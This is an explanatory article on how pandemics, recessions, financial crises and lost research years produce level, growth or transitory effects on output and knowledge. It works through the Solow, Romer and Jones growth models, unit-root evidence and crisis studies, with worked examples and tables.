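# Level Effects and Growth Effects: How Pandemics and Other One-Off Shocks Shape Long-Run Economic and Scientific Progress

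## What is the difference between a level effect and a growth effect?

In economics, a level effect is a lasting proportional shift, up or down, in something that grows, after which it grows at its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate itself, so the gap from the old path keeps widening. The thing that grows is usually a country's output, but it can also be a body of scientific knowledge or anything else that compounds. The distinction matters most when judging how a pandemic, a war or a financial crisis affected the decades after it. A country that comes out of a pandemic 5 percent poorer and then grows as before has a different problem from one that comes out growing more slowly, even if the two look alike for years.

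A shock has a transitory effect if output falls and then catches up, so that ten years later nobody could find the shock in the figures. All of these effects are defined by comparison with the old path, meaning the course the quantity would have followed without the shock. That path can only be estimated, never observed, and some of the disagreement about what crises do is disagreement about how to estimate it.

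### Steady growth as a straight line

By output, economists usually mean gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Output per head divides this by the population and is a closer measure of living standards. Total output can grow simply because more people are working. In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, the economist Robert Lucas (1988) cites US estimates for 1909 to 1957 in which output grew 2.9 percent a year and hours worked grew 1.3 percent, so output per hour grew only about 1.6 percent. A shock that kills people can lower total output while raising output per head. If a plague kills a tenth of the population and total output falls by 5 percent, output per head rises by more than 5 percent.

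Trend growth is the average rate over a span long enough for booms and recessions to wash out. In the United States it has been remarkably steady. Boppart and Klenow, in *Growth*, a textbook chapter, put the growth of US GDP per head at about 1.5 percent a year over the past two centuries, and the growth of output per hour in private business at 2.37 percent a year from 1948 to 2020. Take 2 percent, a round figure between those, as the growth rate of an imaginary economy. If output per head starts at y0 and grows at a constant rate g, then after t years it is

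y(t) = y0·e^(gt)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln y(t) = ln y0 + gt

which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. Hence the habit of drawing long-run growth on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios. On Boppart and Klenow's chart of US GDP per head, the steps from 4 to 8, 16, 32 and 64 thousand dollars are all the same height, and two centuries of American growth come out as something close to a straight line.

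A level effect can look like a growth effect on an ordinary chart. Suppose two economies both grow at 2 percent a year and one is always 5 percent poorer. When the richer one has an output of 100 per head, the gap is 5. Fifty years later it is about 13.5. The poorer economy seems to be falling further behind, although it is growing at the same rate and is still 5 percent poorer. On a logarithmic chart the two lines are parallel.

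### Three paths after a shock

If a shock hits the imaginary economy when its output per head is 100, output could fall 5 percent and then recover fully, which takes growth of about 3 percent a year for five years instead of 2. Output could also fall 5 percent and never recover the loss, so that it follows 0.95·y0·e^(gt), a parallel line just below the old one. Economists call such a lasting loss scarring, or hysteresis. Or the shock could leave output unchanged at first but reduce growth from 2 percent to, say, 1.9 percent, which gives a flatter line.

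| Years after the shock | Old path | Return to the old path | Parallel lower path | Flatter path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 5 | 110.5 | 110.5 | 105.0 | 110.0 |
| 25 | 164.9 | 164.9 | 156.6 | 160.8 |
| 50 | 271.8 | 271.8 | 258.2 | 258.6 |

The flatter path is harder to spot. After ten years it is only 1 percent below the old path, a gap that an ordinary recession could easily hide. It takes 51 years to fall 5 percent behind, and from then on it drops further and further below the parallel path, so the distinction matters more over longer horizons. Real shocks can also do both, lowering output and then slowing its growth. Which path follows depends on what the shock destroyed and on how growth works.

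### Why a dip in growth leaves a lower level

The growth rate is the slope of the line, and the level of output is the sum of all the growth so far. Suppose growth in the imaginary economy drops from 2 percent to about minus 0.6 percent for two years and then returns to 2 percent. The growth rate has fully recovered, but the economy never makes up the roughly 5 percent of growth it missed, so output stays about 5 percent below the old path. A finance minister who announces that growth is back to normal may mean only that the growth rate has recovered.

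To return to its old path, an economy needs a period of faster-than-normal growth. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, argues in its study of bank regulation, *An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010), that there is no reason to expect this faster growth after a banking crisis that has reduced what the economy can produce. Writing for the International Monetary Fund, Cerra and Saxena (2018) argue in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* that it usually doesn't occur after recessions of any type.

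One year of fast growth also doesn't show whether a shock has had a level effect or a growth effect. Suppose output in the imaginary economy falls to 10 percent below the old path in one year and recovers half of the shortfall in the next. Output goes from 100 to 91.8 and then to 98.8. It grows 7.7 percent in the second year, nearly four times the normal rate, but is still 5 percent below the old path. If growth then settles at 2 percent, the shock has had a level effect despite the rebound. Longer averages can mislead in the same way if they start from a low point. Lucas notes that US output grew about 5 percent a year from the bottom of the Great Depression in 1933 to 1957, but close to 3 percent a year when measured from one business-cycle peak to another.

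The US government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 is a small and unusually clear example of a transitory effect. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025) projects the effects of shutdowns lasting four, six and eight weeks. The shutdown lasted 43 days, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*, so the six-week scenario is the relevant one. In that scenario, the shutdown lowers annualized growth by 1.5 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025 and raises it by 2.2 points in the first quarter of 2026, as agencies catch up on delayed purchases and federal workers spend their back pay. The effect on growth then turns slightly negative as the boost fades, and output is back on its old path by the end of 2026. The faster growth in the first quarter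 of 2026 is therefore a temporary rebound rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

Even so, the country never gets back about $11 billion of output, mostly because furloughed employees did not do their jobs during those weeks. The lasting change in the level of output is therefore separate from the total output lost. After a transitory effect, output returns to its previous path and the total lost is finite. After a level effect, the total keeps growing every year. In the imaginary economy, a permanent 5 percent loss adds up to about 55 percent of one year's initial output over the first decade, and without discounting, the total grows without limit. If future losses are discounted at a rate r above the growth rate g, the total is L/(r − g) years of initial output, where L is the proportional loss. At r = 5 percent, that is 0.05/0.03, or about 1.7 years.

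The Basel Committee's survey of research on banking crises shows how far apart these measures can be. Among studies that found a permanent gap in output, the median gap was around 6 percent. The median discounted total loss was 158 percent of a year's pre-crisis output in studies that allowed for permanent effects, against 19 percent in studies that assumed the economy eventually catches up. The studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but most of the difference comes from that assumption. When a newspaper reports "the cost of the crisis," it helps to know which measure it is using.

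Whether a shock appears to have caused a lasting loss can depend on the old path chosen for comparison. In Boppart and Klenow's figures, US output per hour grew 2.80 percent a year from 1995 to 2007 and only 1.64 percent from 2007 to 2020. If the 1995–2007 rate had continued, output per hour in 2020 would have been well above its actual level, which was about 14 percent below that path. The shortfall is about 9 percent if the path uses the average rate for 1948–2020, and there is none if it uses the 1.54 percent rate of 1973–1995. Forecasters who estimate the path by smoothing actual output understate the loss, because the bad years lower the average. Cerra and Saxena point out that the gap between actual and potential US output (what the economy could sustainably produce) closed after the financial crisis mostly because forecasters kept cutting their estimates of potential output.

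### Lost output as lost time

A level effect has a second description, which is often easier to grasp: everything arrives late. Suppose a shock permanently lowers output by a fraction L, and call the delay d. By definition, the lower path reaches at time t + d the level that the old path reached at time t:

(1 − L)·y0·e^(g(t+d)) = y0·e^(gt)

Dividing both sides by y0·e^(gt) leaves (1 − L)·e^(gd) = 1, and so

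d = −ln(1 − L)/g

For a 5 percent loss and 2 percent growth, the delay is −ln(0.95)/0.02 = 0.0513/0.02, or about 2.6 years. The economy reaches every later standard of living 2.6 years after it would have on the old path. Because the formula doesn't depend on the date t, the delay is the same in ten years as in two hundred. On the flatter path, with growth of 1.9 percent instead of 2, the delay starts at zero and lengthens by about one year in every nineteen, passing 2.6 years around the fiftieth year.

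Dividing L by g gives a good estimate of the delay for small losses (5/2 = 2.5 years) but understates it for large ones. Losing half of all output at 2 percent growth sets an economy back almost 35 years, the time output takes to double, while the formula gives 25.

The same permanent loss sets an economy back by more years when growth is slower. Lucas reports that income per head grew 7.0 percent a year in South Korea and 1.4 percent in India between 1960 and 1980. At those rates, a permanent 5 percent loss would have set South Korea back about nine months and India about 3.7 years. The formula breaks down when there is no growth, because an economy that isn't growing never regains its old level. This matters for the centuries before industrialization, when growth was very slow.

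### Where the terms come from

The standard reference for the two terms is Lucas's 1988 paper, which defines them in terms of a balanced growth path, along which output, capital and consumption per head all grow at constant rates. A growth effect changes the growth rate along such a path, while a level effect raises or lowers the path without changing its growth rate. Lucas took the idea from the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Solow's surprising result was that a country that permanently saves and invests more ends up richer but does not grow faster forever. Such a country must grow faster "for a while", as Solow (1987) put it in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*.

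Lucas thought that even careful economists kept confusing level effects with growth effects. For example, several poor countries had grown quickly after removing trade barriers, and leading surveys credited the removal. But in the model he was using, removing a barrier has a level effect. Suppose the barrier had cost 5 percent of output, which Lucas calls an enormous amount, and the gain arrives over ten years. That adds half a percentage point to annual growth for a decade and nothing afterward. Lucas considered the larger growth spurts in the data a puzzle for the theory. He also had lasting changes in mind, such as a new tax rate or saving habit, so whether a temporary shock like a pandemic or a war can have a permanent effect is a separate question.

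Tax reform is the most common example in everyday politics. President Trump and his advisers argued that a major reform would permanently lift US growth from roughly 2 percent a year to 3 percent or more. In *Tax Reform Affects The Level Of Economic Output*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Benjamin Page replied that even an ideal reform would more likely raise output once. Lower taxes on wages draw some people into work, but employment stops rising once people have adjusted. Lower taxes on profits encourage investment, but as the stock of machines grows, more of them wear out each year, until replacing them absorbs the extra investment. Growth is faster while output rises to its new level, then returns to its old rate.

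Official projections show a similar but messier pattern for the large US tax and spending law of July 2025. CBO (2026) expects the law to raise demand at first and, over the longer term, the economy's potential output. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that growth will pick up in 2026, helped by the law and the rebound from the shutdown, and then average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. That forecast also reflects tariffs, immigration enforcement and artificial intelligence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tax cuts.

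The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, calls a level effect "temporary" and a growth effect "permanent". Those labels describe the change in the growth rate; the change in output is permanent in both cases. The OBR also describes the evidence on taxes and public spending as mixed. The combination of taxes seems to affect the level of output, several studies find no link between tax and long-run growth, and there is some support for a growth effect from spending on education and infrastructure. Page likewise allows that tax policy might encourage invention, and with it the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), but economists understand the sources of that growth so poorly that few models try to include the link.

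## What does growth theory say happens after a one-off loss?

The outcome depends on what the shock destroyed. An economy can rebuild factories by saving, but it cannot quickly replace people, and growth models differ on whether it ever makes up for a year of missed discoveries. Solow's 1956 model deals well with lost factories and workers, but it takes new technology as given, so studying missed discoveries requires models in which people do research.

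### Lost machines and buildings

In Solow's model a country produces output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, roads) and labour L, with a level of technology A that makes each worker more effective:

Y = K^α·(AL)^(1−α)

The exponent α is about one third, roughly the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The number of workers grows at rate n and technology improves at rate g, both for reasons outside the model. People invest a fixed share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year. If k stands for K/(AL), capital per effective worker, the model comes down to one equation for its change over time:

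dk/dt = s·k^α − (n + g + δ)·k

The term s·k^α is what the country invests. The term (n + g + δ)·k is upkeep, the investment needed to hold k steady by replacing worn-out machines, equipping new workers and keeping pace with technology. Because α is below one, doubling k doubles upkeep but less than doubles investment. The two are equal at one positive value of k, and k moves toward that value whether it starts above or below it.

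Now suppose an earthquake destroys 10 percent of the capital but kills nobody. Output falls only about 3.5 percent (0.9^(1/3) = 0.9655), because all the workers are still there to use the remaining capital. Investment also falls about 3.5 percent, but the investment needed to maintain the remaining capital falls 10 percent, and the difference goes into rebuilding.

The growth rate of k, s·k^(α−1) − (n + g + δ), determines how fast the economy rebuilds. When k is x percent too low, s·k^(α−1) is about (1 − α)·x percent above its steady-state value of n + g + δ, so the gap closes at the rate (1 − α)(n + g + δ). With α = 1/3, n = 1 percent, g = 2 percent and δ = 5 percent, 5.3 percent of the gap closes each year. Half of the gap closes in 13 years and three quarters in 26. The effect is temporary because the earthquake changed neither A nor L, so the economy returns to its old path. The recovery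 would be hard to see in the statistics because it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year.

Other reasonable assumptions give quite different speeds. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1990), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, set n + g + δ at 6 percent, which gives a half-life of 17 years. They then added human capital, the skills people acquire through schooling, which a country also has to build up out of its income. If human capital earns another third of income, the half-life doubles to 35 years. At that speed, they note, almost half of the displacement from the Second World War would have remained in 1985. Their cross-country data fitted the slower speed better. McQuinn and Whelan, in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, argue that the usual statistical methods make convergence look slower than it is when technology is subject to random shocks.

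Recovery is also faster if people save more after a disaster, which Solow's fixed saving rate rules out. *Economic Growth Effects of Alternative Climate Change Impact Channels in Economic Modeling* (Piontek, Kalkuhl and colleagues, 2019) simulates a world economy in which a planner chooses the saving rate. A one-off shock that destroys 38 percent of all capital cuts output by 15 percent in 2050. The saving rate then rises, and half of the output loss is gone in less than ten years.

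### Lost workers

A disease that kills 10 percent of workers but leaves machines intact has a different result. Total output falls 6.8 percent at once, but output per worker rises 3.6 percent because each survivor has 11 percent more capital to work with. Investment is now too low to maintain this higher level of capital per worker, so it shrinks back toward its normal value. Half of the survivors' gain disappears in 13 years. Output per worker returns to its old path, while total output keeps falling relative to its old path until it is 10 percent below, where it stays. The disease therefore has a favourable but transitory effect on living standards and a level effect on the size of the economy. Economic historians have looked for this gain to survivors after the Black Death.

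Total output recovers only if the population does. In simulations by Piontek and colleagues, half of the damage from losing a fifth of the labour force was gone after 40 to 50 years. This happened only because they assumed that the population approaches a fixed ceiling of 10.5 billion, so a smaller population grows faster until it catches up. If the population instead grows at a fixed rate n, as in Solow's model, it never makes up the loss.

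In the equations, a fall in technology works like a loss of workers, but without the windfall. If A drops 10 percent, output per worker drops 6.8 percent immediately and 10 percent in the end, as the country gives up capital it can no longer use profitably. Piontek and colleagues describe this as a permanent level effect. None of the shocks they studied changed the long-run growth rate, and they found it "difficult to imagine a one-time shock" that could, although repeated shocks might.

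A sudden drop in A is hard to interpret, because engineers don't forget a tenth of what they know when there is a recession or an epidemic. But a shock can stop people from learning new things, and working out how much is lost as a result requires a theory of where A comes from.

### A missed year of research

Paul Romer's 1990 theory, the most influential one, is based on the observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person, and research done in one place can raise incomes everywhere.

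A general equation for the production of ideas is

dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^φ

where A is now the stock of ideas, S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, some of them are finding the same ones. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas make good tools and negative if earlier researchers have used up the easy discoveries. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

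g_A = θ·S^λ / A^(1−φ)

Romer set φ equal to 1. The denominator is then always 1, and growth depends only on how many people do research. If all research stops for one year in a world where knowledge normally grows 2 percent a year, knowledge stands still for that year and then grows at 2 percent again, from a base 2 percent lower than it would have been. The gap never closes, and every later discovery comes a year late. This is a pure level effect. A permanent loss of a tenth of all researchers has a growth effect instead, because it cuts growth from 2 percent to 1.8 percent (with λ = 1). Knowledge is then 9.5 percent below its old path after 50 years and 18 percent below after a century, and the gap keeps growing.

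But the same equation makes growth accelerate whenever the number of researchers rises. Research employment in the United States grew 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003, according to Charles Jones, which is enough to double it. By this equation, growth should have doubled too. Instead, productivity growth in US private business averaged 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 and has averaged 0.6 percent since, according to *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023). *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) had already rejected the link between the number of researchers and the speed of growth as inconsistent with the record of industrial economies, and modified Romer's model to remove it.

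The modification is to let φ be less than 1, which produces semi-endogenous growth. Proportional gains in knowledge now get harder to make as knowledge accumulates. Growth can be steady only if S^λ and A^(1−φ) rise at the same rate, which requires

g_A = λn/(1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. In the long run researchers cannot multiply faster than people do, so n ends up as population growth. A constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

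This changes what happens after the missing year. Multiply both sides of the equation for ideas by (1 − φ)·A^(−φ), and it becomes

d(A^(1−φ))/dt = (1 − φ)·θ·S^λ

The stock of ideas no longer appears on the right-hand side, so A^(1−φ) is a running total of all past research, with each year's effort counted as S^λ. A year without research lowers this total by a fixed amount. On a steady path the total grows at the rate λn, so the loss, as a share of the total, shrinks at that rate. For small losses, the proportional gap in A shrinks at the same rate. The gap shrinks because researchers who return after a lost year still have easier discoveries left to make, so they advance slightly faster than they otherwise would have.

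The recovery is slow. With λ = 1 and n = 1 percent, the economy regains half of the lost knowledge in 69 years. After a century, knowledge is still about 0.7 percent below where it would have been, a delay of a little over four months. But the number of researchers has been growing faster than the population. Jones puts their growth at 3.0 percent a year from 2003 to 2018 in the rich countries of the OECD plus China and Russia. At that pace, half of the gap closes in 23 years. The number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever, but there is still plenty of room for it to do so, because only one or two people in a thousand work in research today.

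The table shows the percentage by which knowledge remains below its old path after a year without research, when it normally grows 2 percent a year.

| Years after the lost year | φ = 1 (Romer) | φ < 1, researchers grow 1% a year | φ < 1, researchers grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

### A permanently smaller research workforce

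In Jones's version, unlike Romer's, a lasting cut in the number of researchers does not lower growth forever. On a steady path the stock of ideas is proportional to S^(λ/(1−φ)), so a smaller workforce eventually puts knowledge on a lower path with the same growth rate, but the transition is very slow. With 2 percent growth, λ = 1 and n = 1 percent (which together imply φ = 0.5), losing a tenth of all researchers lowers growth to 1.8 percent at first, exactly as in Romer's model. Growth takes about 75 years to recover half of that shortfall. After 25 years knowledge is 4.4 percent below its old path, against 4.9 percent in Romer's model, a difference too small to detect in the data. After a century the gap is 18 percent in Romer's model and 12 percent in Jones's, where it eventually settles at 19 percent.

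One-off gains also take a long time to play out. Jones estimates that since the 1950s population growth has accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person. The rest came from changes that have level effects: more schooling, a larger share of people in work, a larger share of them in research, and less waste of talent and resources. Together they have kept growth high for more than half a century. Jones estimates that growth would settle at 0.3 percent a year once they run out.

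The size of the level loss from a smaller population is uncertain. Jones uses an elasticity of about one third, meaning that a population 10 percent smaller, with the same share of people in research, eventually has 3.5 percent less income per person. Estimates based on European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 are higher, from 0.7 to 1.3, which would make the loss 7 to 13 percent. Jones suspects that these estimates partly reflect activity moving between regions, which would cancel out in a national total.

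Combined with Solow's model, this predicts that a catastrophe that kills many people worldwide would make the survivors richer for some decades than they would have been, because each would have more capital. Their descendants would be poorer than they would have been, because there would be fewer people to find ideas. This second effect depends on the number of researchers in the world. Jones notes that nobody believes Luxembourg or Singapore grows only on ideas from its own researchers, so a plague confined to a small country would deprive it of very few ideas.

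In semi-endogenous growth models, a shock can still affect long-run growth if it permanently changes how fast the population grows. If the number of researchers shrinks year after year, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling, even in Romer's version (φ = 1). For instance, if knowledge is growing 1 percent a year when the number of researchers begins to fall 1 percent a year, knowledge can still rise by a factor of about 2.7 with φ = 1, but only 1.6 with φ = −2. An epidemic that killed many people without changing birth rates would lower the level of living standards, while one that permanently pushed birth rates below replacement would eventually end their growth.

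### How much harder are ideas getting to find?

The main estimates of φ come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* divides productivity growth by the number of researchers working on it, for the whole US economy and for particular industries, products and firms. If φ were 1, this ratio would stay constant, but it fell sharply in almost every case. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. This pace held for decades, but by the end of the period studied, maintaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

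With λ = 1, their data imply a φ of about −2 for the US economy as a whole, about 0.8 for computer chips, and between −5 and −6 for corn and soybeans. A lower λ would bring all of these values closer to 1. They also give a rough recovery speed for each field, because the running total of research grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. For the economy, where ideas add about 1 percent a year to productivity, the recovery speed is 3 percent a year and the loss has a half-life of 23 years. For chips, where density grows 35 percent a year, the speed is 7 percent and the half-life is about 10 years. Chips are closest to Romer's assumption, but the field grows so fast that a lost year soon becomes a small share of its total research.

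Two later studies dispute the conclusion, though perhaps less than their titles suggest. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* tracks US firms' patents over 45 years and finds that firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to. Firms whose patents grow faster also still see faster growth in output per worker. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) uses census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the returns to research rose sharply. It also finds that new ideas now make rivals' technologies obsolete sooner, which makes each innovation worth less.

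Both findings are compatible with φ below 1. In the equation, an idea is a proportional gain in productivity, whereas a patent may bring a large gain or none. Jones also cautions that patents granted in 1980 and 2020 are hard to compare because the laws have changed. If research yields more patents and helps firms win more business from competitors while national productivity grows no faster, a constant research effort doesn't produce constant growth. An OECD review essay on the debate found considerable agreement that steady proportional improvement has tended to require more and more research.

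Some economists have tried to save Romer's result by applying it to each product separately. They argue that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. In these models a larger population does not speed up growth, but a permanent cut in the share of people doing research would still slow it. Evidence from Bloom and colleagues counts against these models too, because they found research productivity falling within single products.

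For the world as a whole, a φ below 1 is the better-supported assumption, so the loss from an interrupted year of research should fade. The estimates are much too imprecise to determine whether half of it would fade in 20 years or 70.

### How a slump becomes a lasting loss

The shocks discussed so far destroyed something or stopped research directly. A recession may do neither, but it gives firms reasons to put off spending on research.

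*The scars of supply shocks* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2023) models a one-off loss in an economy where firms pay for innovation now to earn profits from better products later. A temporary shock, such as a pandemic that closes workplaces or a jump in energy prices, reduces what the economy can produce. If firms expect the shock to last into next year, they expect fewer buyers for a better product, so they have less reason to invent it. Innovation also becomes more expensive to fund, because households whose incomes are unusually low want money now rather than later. Firms therefore cut spending on innovation, and productivity grows more slowly for a few years. When the shock has passed, innovation and growth return to normal, but output stays on a lower path.

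Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example starts with a 3 percent fall in what the economy can produce, and half of the remaining loss fades each year. In normal times, spending on innovation is 2 percent of GDP and productivity grows 2 percent a year. In the model, output ends up permanently a little over 2 percent below its old path, so most of the temporary loss becomes permanent. Fornaro and Wolf consider effects of this size realistic, citing a study by Bluedorn and Leigh of professional forecasters in 38 countries. In that study, an unexpected 1 percent fall in output led forecasters to lower their predictions of output ten years ahead by about 1 percent. This suggests that forecasters don't expect a full recovery, though their forecasts may turn out to be wrong.

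The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is more doubtful. The same equations imply that firms cut innovation spending by more than half in the first year, far more than they do in an ordinary recession. The large lasting losses also depend partly on assuming that firms require a real return of 14 percent on innovation. Fornaro and Wolf base that figure on evidence about the rates firms actually use, and they acknowledge that it helps the model produce these losses.

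As in Romer's model, productivity in their model doesn't get harder to improve as it rises, so the gap never closes. If φ were below 1, the gap would close at the speeds worked out above. A loss that takes 23 to 69 years to halve is effectively permanent for a government planning a budget, though it would disappear over several centuries.

Cuts in ordinary investment do less lasting harm. A machine a firm never bought leaves the same gap as one an earthquake destroyed, and the economy fills it in the same way. When Piontek and colleagues let investment also raise productivity in their simulation, every type of shock did more damage, but for destroyed capital the remaining extra loss was less than half a percent of GDP. The loss was much larger and lasted longer after shocks to workers and their productivity, because those shocks already took decades to fade.

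In the Fornaro and Wolf model, if the central bank raises interest rates to fight the inflation that comes with the shock, demand falls and firms, expecting lower profits, cut innovation again. Fornaro and Wolf suggest combining higher rates with subsidies for business investment.

### What each model predicts

Automating research would make growth depend less on the number of human researchers. In the model that Jones sets out, when machines do a share m of research tasks and λ = 1, long-run growth is n/(1 − φ − m). This rate rises with m, and there is no steady rate once m reaches 1 − φ. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect the acceleration to come late, because the tasks that machines can't yet do limit the gains from automating the others until nearly all tasks are automated.

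With human researchers, the models make the following predictions for income per person, except where the table mentions total output.

| What the shock removes | Solow | Romer (φ = 1) | Jones (φ < 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Transitory effect; half of the loss gone in about 13 years | The same, if research continues | The same, if research continues |
| People, for good | Temporary gain per worker; level effect on total output | Temporary gain, then a growth effect, because there are fewer researchers | Temporary gain, then a level effect that builds up over decades |
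| A year of new ideas | Technology comes from outside the model; a one-off drop has a level effect | Level effect; every later idea arrives a year late | Transitory effect; half of the loss gone in 23 to 69 years |
| Part of the research workforce, for good | Not in the model | Growth effect | Level effect that looks like a growth effect for decades |

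## Do economies return to their old path after recessions, financial crises and wars?

Economies usually return to their old path after mild recessions. After deep ones, most are still below it ten or twenty years later, and the quick recoveries of Germany and Japan after 1945 are exceptions. It is harder to tell whether a shock ever changes the growth rate permanently, because growth varies so much from year to year that a small lasting change could take centuries to detect.

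### Trends and unit roots

On a logarithmic chart the old path is a straight line, and actual output wanders around it. A simple way to describe the wandering is

ln y(t) = a + gt + c(t), where c(t) = ρ·c(t−1) + e(t)

Here c is the gap between output and its trend, e is this year's surprise, good or bad, and ρ is the share of last year's gap that carries over into this year. If ρ is below 1, output is trend-stationary, meaning that every gap fades and output returns to its trend. If ρ equals 1, output has a unit root, and each surprise permanently moves its future path up or down by the full size of the surprise. Shocks therefore have transitory effects in a trend-stationary economy and level effects in an economy with a unit root. Neither has growth effects, because g never changes.

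Suppose a shock lowers output by 5 percent and a fraction ρ of the loss carries over each year. With ρ = 0.8, the loss falls to about half a percent after ten years, and with ρ = 1 it stays at 5 percent. With ρ = 0.97, it is 3.7 percent after ten years and 1.1 percent after fifty, so for most of a working life output behaves much as if it had a unit root.

Until the early 1980s, most economists assumed that output returned to its old trend after a recession. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested 14 long US series and could rule out a unit root in only one of them, unemployment. A few years later, John Campbell and Greg Mankiw estimated that a surprise 1 percent rise in US output should raise forecasts of output in the distant future by more than 1 percent. If that was right, recessions lowered output permanently.

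Failing to rule out a unit root is weak evidence for one, though. *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (Rudebusch 1992) found that Nelson and Plosser's tests could not separate a unit root from models in which shocks fade. *Unit Roots in Real GNP* (Christiano and Eichenbaum 1989) found that a small change to the model could reverse the answer. US output seemed to have a unit root when growth depended on its last two values and the last two surprises, but it seemed to return to its trend when growth depended on the last three of each. Neither the data nor economic theory gave any reason to prefer one version. The paper concluded that we don't know whether real GNP has a unit root, and that it may not matter.

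They also objected, more fundamentally, that the two models differ only in how a shock affects output in the infinitely distant future, which no finite record covers. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a few decades of data is extrapolating from short-run behaviour, and the conclusion depends on how they extrapolate.

Later studies of longer records, which Cerra, Fatás and Saxena review in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, gave mixed results. Pierre Perron found that if the US trend is allowed to shift once, at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, the remaining fluctuations look temporary. John Cochrane compared how much US output varies over decades with how much it varies from year to year, on a scale where 1 means that every surprise is permanent and 0 means that none is. He got about one third. But Timothy Cogley repeated the exercise for nine rich countries from 1871 to 1985 and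 got an average of 1.16. The United States, which supplied most of the data for this debate, turned out to be unusually stable.

### How much data would a growth effect need?

Growth effects are harder still to detect. Suppose an economy grew at exactly 2 percent before a shock and grows at 1.9 percent afterwards, and that yearly growth varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average growth over n years then has a standard error of 2/√n. For a 0.1-point fall to equal two standard errors,

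0.1 = 2 × 2/√n, so √n = 40 and n = 1,600 years

Detecting a fall of 0.5 points requires √n = 8, or 64 years of data. Even this is optimistic, because a real fall of that size would pass the two-standard-error test only about half the time. The calculation also assumes that we know the old growth rate exactly, that growth is equally variable in every century and that no other shock interferes. If we have to estimate the old rate from an equally long record before the shock, we need 128 years on each side.

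If each year's growth is independent of earlier growth, output has a unit root, because a bad year is not followed by faster growth to make up the loss. If output returns to its trend, faster growth does follow, and the errors cancel instead of accumulating. If yearly growth still varies by 2 points but a fifth of any gap from trend closes each year (ρ = 0.8), fitting a trend line would reveal the 0.1-point fall in growth in about 70 years and the 0.5-point fall in about 20. The time needed to detect a growth effect therefore depends heavily on whether output returns to its trend, which unit-root tests have not settled.

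Economists therefore study many countries at once. In the unit-root case, ten years of surprises add up to a standard deviation of 6.3 percent of output, so a 5 percent loss in one country cannot be distinguished from ordinary variation. Averaged over seven unrelated crises, a loss of that size is two standard errors from zero. A growth slowdown of 0.1 percentage points a year lowers output by only 1 percent after ten years, so detecting it to the same standard would take 160 unrelated crises. In practice, more crises are needed because they tend to strike many countries together. Cross-country studies can detect level effects large enough to matter to governments, but they mostly cannot detect small growth effects.

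### After financial crises

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, did the most to establish that the losses last. For 190 countries, they estimated how each year's growth depends on past growth and on crises, then added up the shortfalls to trace the level of output. On average, output ended about 5 percent below its old path after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, about 10 percent below after a banking crisis, and about 15 percent below when both happened together. They found no significant rebound after financial crises. At 2 percent growth, a 10 percent loss puts output a little over five years behind.

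In *Recovery from Financial Crises*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2014) tracked income per head around 100 systemic banking crises. Income took about eight years on average to return to its pre-crisis level, and 43 percent of the episodes included a second dip. An economy that would have grown 2 percent a year without the crisis, but has only regained its starting point after eight years, is still about 15 percent below its old path.

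In 2009, economists argued publicly about whether US output would return to its earlier trend. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, forecast that output would grow at nearly twice its long-run rate and be back on trend by 2011. Mankiw objected on his blog, citing the unit-root research. Paul Krugman and Brad DeLong answered that unemployment certainly has no unit root, since it falls after it has been high, and that falling unemployment normally brings fast growth. The forecast was wrong, and *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries* (Cerra and Saxena 2017) reports that US growth averaged 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2017, against 2.7 percent from 2000 to 2007. Unemployment fell, as Krugman and DeLong expected, but without fast growth.

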